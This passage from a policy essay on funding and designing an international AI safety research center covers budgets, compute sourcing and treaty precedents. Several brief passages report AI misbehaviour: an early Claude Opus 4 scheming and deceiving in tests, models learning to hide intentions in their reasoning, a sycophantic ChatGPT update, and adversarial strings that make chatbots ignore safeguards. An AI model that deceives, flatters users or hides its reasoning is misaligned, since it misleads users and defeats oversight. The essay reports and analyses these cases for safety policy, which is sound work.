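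Safety researchers share these machines with people who study the climate, medicines and other subjects, so they can't have all of that capacity. A center with a 10% share of Isambard-AI would have the equivalent of about 545 chips. That is enough for one full fine-tuning of the large model and about 26 running copies, so the public machines are useful even though they are small by company standards.

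The British government has committed up to £750 million to a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The machine could cost more than 11 times UK AISI's current annual budget, which is one reason a center would want to share national machines before building its own.

### A yearly budget for 200 researchers

The budget below shows what a center might cost. The low version includes salaries at UK AISI levels and 1,000 rented chips. The high version includes salaries closer to what companies pay and 5,000 purchased chips.

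| Yearly cost | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers | £28.7 million | £58.5 million |
| Support staff | £6 million | £12 million |
| Chips | £17.5 million | £110 million |
| Fees for commercial AI models | £6 million | £24 million |
| Offices, storage, security and travel | £10 million | £25 million |
| **Total** | **£68 million** | **£230 million** |

In the low version, researchers earn an average of £110,000, the middle of the pay range for UK AISI's fifth level. Pension contributions and the employer's national insurance bring the cost per researcher to about £144,000. In the high version, the average salary is £225,000, with another 30% for pensions and other costs. The center has 80 support staff at £75,000 each in the low version and 120 at £100,000 each in the high version.

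The rented chips cost £2 an hour and run all year. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate works out to €80,000, or about £70,000, per purchased chip. Spread over four years, that is £17,500 a year, and electricity, repairs and operators might add £4,500.

The model fees pay for AI research assistants at $4 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. In the low version of the budget, each researcher uses five assistants for 2,000 hours a year, and in the high version, each uses ten for 4,000 hours. The budget uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

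The totals are rough because the support staff, office costs and number of chips are guesses. UK AISI's budget suggests the totals are reasonable. It comes to at most £660,000 for each member of its technical staff, or £132 million for a technical staff of 200. That includes some grants and policy work, but the public computers are probably paid for separately.

Moving from the low salaries to the high ones would add about £30 million a year to the budget, compared with more than £90 million for the larger cluster. A center that had trouble hiring could therefore raise salaries substantially by giving up some chips. The obstacle to higher pay is more likely to be political, because ministers would have to defend paying public employees more than they earn themselves.

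If ten countries split the cost of the low version equally, each would pay £6.8 million a year. That is small for a rich country, but it is about 90% of the US agency's whole budget.

### Buying, renting, borrowing or accepting gifts

Buying chips gives a center the most control. Nobody can cancel its access, and it can keep sensitive work on its own premises. But 5,000 chips would cost about £350 million upfront and might be slow compared with newer ones within a few years. The center would also need a building with enough power.

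Renting chips is easier to start and stop than owning them. In 2025, smaller cloud companies commonly charged $2–3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, though newer chips cost more and prices change quickly. At £22,000 a year, a purchased chip costs about £2.50 an hour if it runs constantly, but about £4.20 per hour of use if researchers use it only 60% of the time. A new center with an uneven workload should therefore probably rent first and buy once it knows how much compute it uses.

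**Donated credits** can be large. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and prevent biological threats, has up to £300 million in government money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* puts the public share at £100 million. Arab48 reports that OpenAI is giving £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

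Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash. They can't pay salaries, and a credit for using a closed model doesn't let researchers inspect or retrain it. Cloud credits like those in the Alignment Project are more flexible, because researchers can use them to run any open-weight model. A donor that values its credits at the price it charges customers also gives up less than the stated amount. The lab mainly uses AI to study disease, so it has little reason to criticize its donors, but a safety center would study the donors' own models, and a company could decline to renew its credits after an embarrassing report.

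**Shares of national machines** would let members contribute without sending money abroad. One or two large shares would be much more useful than 100 chips from each of ten countries. Full fine-tuning of the trillion-weight model needs at least 114 chips with very fast connections between them, so it would not fit in any of the ten small shares. Researchers could run evaluations on all ten machines, but they would have to learn ten systems and wait in ten queues. A host government might also refuse time to researchers from certain countries, so the center should get written guarantees before it relies on a single machine.

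Most centers would do well to use a large share of one national machine for routine work, rented chips for busy periods, and a small cluster of their own for sensitive studies. Credits could pay for extra experiments, but a center should be able to run its main program without them.

### What nonprofit laboratories have managed

Private donors have already paid for smaller organizations of this kind. Yoshua Bengio started LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations and a team of more than 15 researchers. His reputation as one of the world's most cited computer scientists probably helped him raise the money and recruit the team. LawZero does not sell AI products, so its researchers can pursue one long-term idea, the Scientist AI, without having to meet a product launch date.

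LawZero shows that a new organization can begin before governments agree on a treaty. But it is much smaller than the budgeted center, and its starting money would fund the low version for only about four months. Resolution's grant of up to £119 million would last about 21 months in the low version, but only six in the high one. Donors could therefore pay for a center's first year or two, but a center with its own large cluster would need government funding almost from the start.

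## Is a safety center a step toward joint development or a substitute for it?

The governments that pay for a safety center may want different things from it. Some supporters hope it will grow into a project that builds frontier models, while others want it because it could make such a project unnecessary. Critics would rather start with an inspection agency or with limits on AI development. Founders have to consider the center's purpose early, because it affects whom they admit, what equipment they buy and what the charter allows.

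### A center as the first stage of a larger project

Brundage describes this route in the most detail. Companies and countries would first make chips and data centers much harder to break into, then work together on safety, and only later combine their efforts to build more capable systems. During the safety stage, companies would test one another's models, and outside scientists would study the internals of the newest models in a secure setting. The partners would also agree on how much risk to accept at each increase in capability.

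Some models and training methods would hold up better than others under this scrutiny. Brundage expects the comparison to create "soft pressure to consolidate capabilities," because it would be hard to justify scaling up a system that everyone had seen fail.

A center could also prepare its members for a joint project by giving them a shared record of what models can do, tools for checking one another's claims, and an organization with staff and working procedures. The reactor partners in Idaho agreed within months partly because they could build on an existing facility.

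At least one head of a frontier developer likes the general idea of collaboration. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He said "I think so" and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But his answer depended on the other companies agreeing, and a research center can't arrange that by itself.

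The soft pressure could also lead a company whose model did badly to withdraw from the tests rather than give up the model. Brundage thinks companies might join a common project to avoid strict regulation or nationalization, so his plan probably depends on governments being willing to threaten one of these.

### Have governments handed over more power later?

A center can become a joint project only if its members later give it things they first withheld, such as model weights, large amounts of compute, or a say in what companies may train. Members of other international agreements have made similar concessions over time, but successful research was usually not the reason.

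Ozone protection is the most encouraging case. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed countries to research, monitoring and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited production of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and its members have tightened the limits several times. But few companies made these chemicals, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support limits when it expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI developers have no safer product to sell in place of the one they would have to restrict.

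The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained power more slowly. When it opened in 1957, it mostly promoted peaceful nuclear technology and had limited rights of inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 greatly extended those rights. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program despite their earlier visits. In 1997, governments agreed on a protocol that allows wider access, though each country can decide whether to accept it.

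Work on a nuclear test ban is a closer match for a center that develops verification tools. In 1976, governments set up a group of scientists from East and West to study how a shared network of seismic stations could detect underground explosions. The group ran several international trials before governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the treaty's monitoring network grew out of its work. That network operates today, but the treaty has not entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Inspectors therefore can't yet demand to visit a suspicious site.

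*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for AI and reviews other treaties. It notes that governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have strengthened it through non-binding measures, but talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

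Euratom shows that joint research does not always lead to joint development. Six European countries founded it in 1957, partly to do nuclear research together. They continued to build their own reactor industries, and Euratom's laboratories later took up other subjects.

In the ozone and IAEA cases, new evidence of danger helped persuade governments to go further. A center might produce such evidence about AI, or at least have methods ready when an accident provided it. But the IAEA's wider protocol came 40 years after the agency opened, and governments probably do not have that long to act on AI.

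### A center as a substitute

The opposite view is that governments should keep safety research separate from the race to build AI. The IDAIS scientists asked states to do this, and De Luca-Baratta's proposed US–China institute would let both countries keep competing.

The best argument for treating a safety center as a substitute is that a joint project would itself be dangerous. Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, tentatively favors a joint project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warns that it could concentrate power, make slow or incompetent decisions, and have more trouble keeping secrets than a purely American one. In Forethought's design, which is based on the international satellite organization Intelsat, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such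 as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries.

The founders of a joint project would still not trust one another, so each government would also have a switch that could shut down the project's data centers and would hold part of the encrypted model weights. A safety center that holds no frontier weights needs none of these precautions. If it fails, its members lose some money and time, but nobody gains control of the world's most powerful AI system.

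It is less clear whether a center would provide most of the benefit of joint development, because a joint project would offer both safety knowledge and time to apply it. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to add, and the leading company has a three-month lead. If the company waits for the safeguard, it ends up three months behind. A joint project with a one-year lead could add the safeguard and still be six months ahead. Unless governments make the company's rivals wait too, a center can help the company only by finding a safeguard that takes less time to add.

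### Do developers use what outsiders find?

A safety center that substitutes for joint development can't give developers orders, so it has to rely on them choosing to use its research. Cases from the past few years suggest that they often use outside research when it is easy to apply or improves their products.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train models on human ratings of paired answers. It skips the reward model and trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Meta used it for Llama 3 the next year because it needed less compute and gave good results. This shows how quickly a method can spread, but Meta would have wanted this one even if it cared nothing about safety.

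Developers also fix specific security flaws quickly. In its 2025 account of working with the American and British institutes, OpenAI says CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. It also describes changes it made after UK AISI reported weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so it probably left out less flattering ones.

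More general problems are harder to fix. In July 2023, Carnegie Mellon researchers and others showed that a program could find strings of odd-looking text that made several chatbots ignore their safeguards. The companies blocked the published strings, but the researchers could easily generate new ones. The companies took the finding seriously but had no general remedy, and a center could have worked on finding one.

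Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it found that the model schemed and deceived too often in tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had since fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in May 2025, but Apollo had no power to delay the launch.

OpenAI's trouble with flattery is the clearest example of a missed opportunity. In April 2025, the company withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model agreed with users too readily. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for this fault in 2023, but OpenAI later said that the tests it used to approve a launch included none specifically for flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it.

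Developers can also fail to follow advice they accept. In 2025, researchers from companies, universities and UK AISI warned that training a model on its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions there. Anthropic has accidentally trained models this way more than once. Preventing such accidents may depend more on better engineering procedures than on new research.

Another weakness of voluntary adoption is that the most careful developers are likely to adopt a safeguard first. Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident and a fourth has a 15% chance. If the risks are independent, there is a 27% chance of at least one accident. A safeguard that halves each developer's risk would lower this to 21% if only the three careful developers used it, and to 14% if all four did. Adoption by the fourth developer reduces the risk slightly more than adoption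 by the other three combined. A center therefore can't judge its influence just by counting how many developers use its work.

### Is a center a distraction from enforcement?

The LessWrong essay against a CERN for AI proposes that governments agree on red lines now, then set up an inspection agency like the IAEA. It argues that red lines already have support. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight. A research center without enforcement power would not change companies' incentives.

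The author helped draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines and so has a stake in this approach. The campaign's initiator, by his own description in Segerie (2026), also heads CeSIA, the French safety group that criticized the Paris declaration for lacking enforcement.

Some evidence suggests that companies neglect measures they could already take. SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice found at any developer would have scored 59%, without any new research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger, but that companies lack the time or desire to take them.

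His colleague Ryan Greenblatt has estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of political will. He puts it at about 45% if companies make roughly their present effort, and about 19% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He earlier put the second figure at about 7%. These are personal judgments, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. If he is roughly right, enforcement would more than halve the risk but still leave a large one. People who favor enforcement generally accept that nobody yet knows how to align a system much smarter than humans.

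Governments have used research as a reason to delay before. In 1980, the US Congress created a ten-year program to study acid rain, which cost about half a billion dollars. The Reagan administration repeatedly said it needed more research before it could support new limits on sulfur. Congress passed the limits in 1990, before the program had published its final assessment. Ministers could also use an AI safety center to delay, by answering each call for regulation with a promise to wait for the center's next report.

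A center causes this harm only if governments would otherwise have done more. They could reduce the danger by setting a date for rules in the agreement that creates the center, so the rules don't depend on the research being complete.

An inspection agency would also need research. The agency described in Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* would know where the largest data centers are and could inspect them for missing chips. Brundage argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, just as nuclear inspections did not prevent one over Iran. Counting chips also doesn't show whether a model can attack a power grid or is hiding what it can do. To find that out, inspectors need reliable evaluations, which a center could develop.

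The distraction argument is stronger against a new laboratory that builds models than against a safety center. The essay predicts that a European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders, whereas the Centre for Future Generations thinks it could start a lasting European technology industry. A safety center doesn't have to catch up with anyone, but it would compete with an inspection agency for evaluators and ministers' attention. If a government can staff only one of the two properly, the essay's order of priorities makes sense.

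### Should limits on development come first?

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further than red lines. It would stop progress, possibly for decades, toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

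The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable.

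The research ban is there because training methods improve, so a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little under six years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one that now takes 5 × 10²⁶, the frontier-scale example used earlier.

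They want the limits early because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Chips also become harder to track as they spread. If companies continued at full speed, a safety center would have to solve the alignment problem before they built a dangerous model, and MIRI thinks the problem is too hard for that. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI systems can solve it quickly, because early systems may be too weak and more capable ones too untrustworthy.

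How convincing this argument is depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they don't try to prove that alignment is very hard. They admit that governments are not yet willing to agree to a halt. It would have serious drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI systems and a great deal of monitoring. As a last resort, the draft agreement allows countries to attack facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence.

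MIRI's own path to the agreement, which it calls hypothetical, leaves room for a center. Governments start funding international safety research in the first stage, then invest in prototype verification tools and shared research infrastructure. The limits take effect only in the fourth stage, and alignment research becomes a main task in the fifth. The halt could end after researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, possibly with a single monitored project building the first superintelligence. Joint safety research would therefore begin before the limits, and joint development might follow the halt.

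The draft could also hinder a center's research. Training even a small model with 7 billion weights can take more than 10²² operations, so each such experiment would need approval. Clusters of as few as 1,000 advanced chips would have to be in a monitored facility. More seriously, inspectors would allow only approved methods in training runs of this size. A researcher who invented a better way to train honest models could not test it at that scale without an exemption. If governments adopt limits like these, the agreement should exempt alignment experiments and have inspectors check that the center does not use the exemption to build stronger models.

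### Restricting only the dangerous abilities

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a narrower limit in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He objects that most plans for an international project would ban all large training runs outside it, including those for useful systems. He would restrict the most dangerous abilities and have governments speed up the development of the most helpful ones.

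He worries most about AI that can automate AI research. If AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, he expects progress to become so fast that people have little time to respond to the problems it causes. An international project would therefore have a monopoly on training runs that are both above a set size and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at developing other potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered diseases. A company could still train a very large model for cancer screening or weather prediction.

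MacAskill thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies can afford training runs of that size. The international project could test a model at regular intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. A company caught breaking the rules could lose the right to train more models, and its staff could go to prison.

The helpful systems he has in mind would forecast events, analyze policy, teach people quickly, help them think through ethical questions, and find agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could support these systems with grants and prizes or by promising to buy them once they exist. For example, they might promise €50 million for a system that predicts the effects of new technology better than a panel of experts. The international project could also build some itself. Even rivals might benefit from each other's progress,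 since both could use a system that helps them find an acceptable treaty.

Companies would probably accept this plan more readily than a general ban, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race. But AI research is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. MacAskill replies that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of fraud. That works for fraud partly because a court can decide after the event, whereas a mistaken decision about an AI model could be irreversible. He also recognizes that someone might retrain a permitted model to give it a prohibited ability.

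The proposal does not mention a safety center, but one could do much of the testing the proposal requires. Suppose a company trains a large model for medical research, and the center's evaluators give it 100 AI research tasks at three points during training. The model completes 5, then 12, then 20. The evaluators then retrain a copy for a week on programming problems, and the copy completes 70. The original looks safe enough to permit, but a week of retraining would turn it into a prohibited system. The evaluators could discover this only if they had enough access to retrain the model. Doing this testing would also make them part of a regulator, which could make companies less open with them.

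A strict version of the rule might deprive the center of its own tools. AI agents have found ways to correct faults in small models by designing and testing training methods, which is AI research. If only the international project could train better agents of this kind, the center would depend on the project for them. The two organizations would then have to work closely together, whatever their founders had intended.

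### Choices that push a center one way or the other

A charter that limits the center to safety research makes it a better substitute for joint development, while one with a procedure for adding tasks makes it a better first step. How easily the center can add tasks depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose ten members each have an independent 90% chance of approving a new task. All ten will approve it only about 35% of the time, but at least seven will do so about 99% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. But a country with leading developers might refuse to join if the others could outvote it. The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this problem by letting a two-thirds majority speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers but requiring a separate amendment to add new ones.

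Founders can also set a date for reconsidering the whole arrangement. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States a majority of the votes and required talks on permanent terms. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped any member's share at 40%. Forethought borrows this idea, proposing that members settle permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Two or three years would make more sense for a safety center, because its members may have to respond to much more capable models by then.

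**Membership.** Close allies could most easily turn a center into a joint project, because they already share some secrets. The nine founding countries Forethought proposes include the Five Eyes allies and four countries important to chipmaking, but not China. China might see a center with the same members as the start of a rival AI program, even if its charter said otherwise. A center that included both the United States and China would be more useful for reducing tension, but it would be limited to research they can safely share. Brundage would start with a small group and add members steadily, but later members may not trust rules or tools they didn't help make.

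**Compute.** A center that owns a large cluster can change its purpose more easily than one that rents chips. With the 5,000 chips in the high version of the budget, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in six months if it did nothing else. That is roughly a sixteenth of the frontier example but 30 times MIRI's limit. Members that want only a safety center could cap the size of any single training run in the charter and publish the cluster's usage records. Members that want to keep joint development possible would be wiser to invest first in the data center's security, as Brundage recommends, because a larger cluster is little use if someone can steal what it produces.

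Research on verifying claims about chips and models would be useful under almost any of these plans. The Future of Life Institute wants both an inspection agency and a joint project, and would let only countries that accept verifiable rules import large numbers of AI chips. MIRI also wants verification research to begin in the first stage of its plan. A center could start with open-weight models and ordinary chips before its members agree on what comes next. As with the seismic network, the center might finish the tools years before governments agree to let inspectors use them fully.
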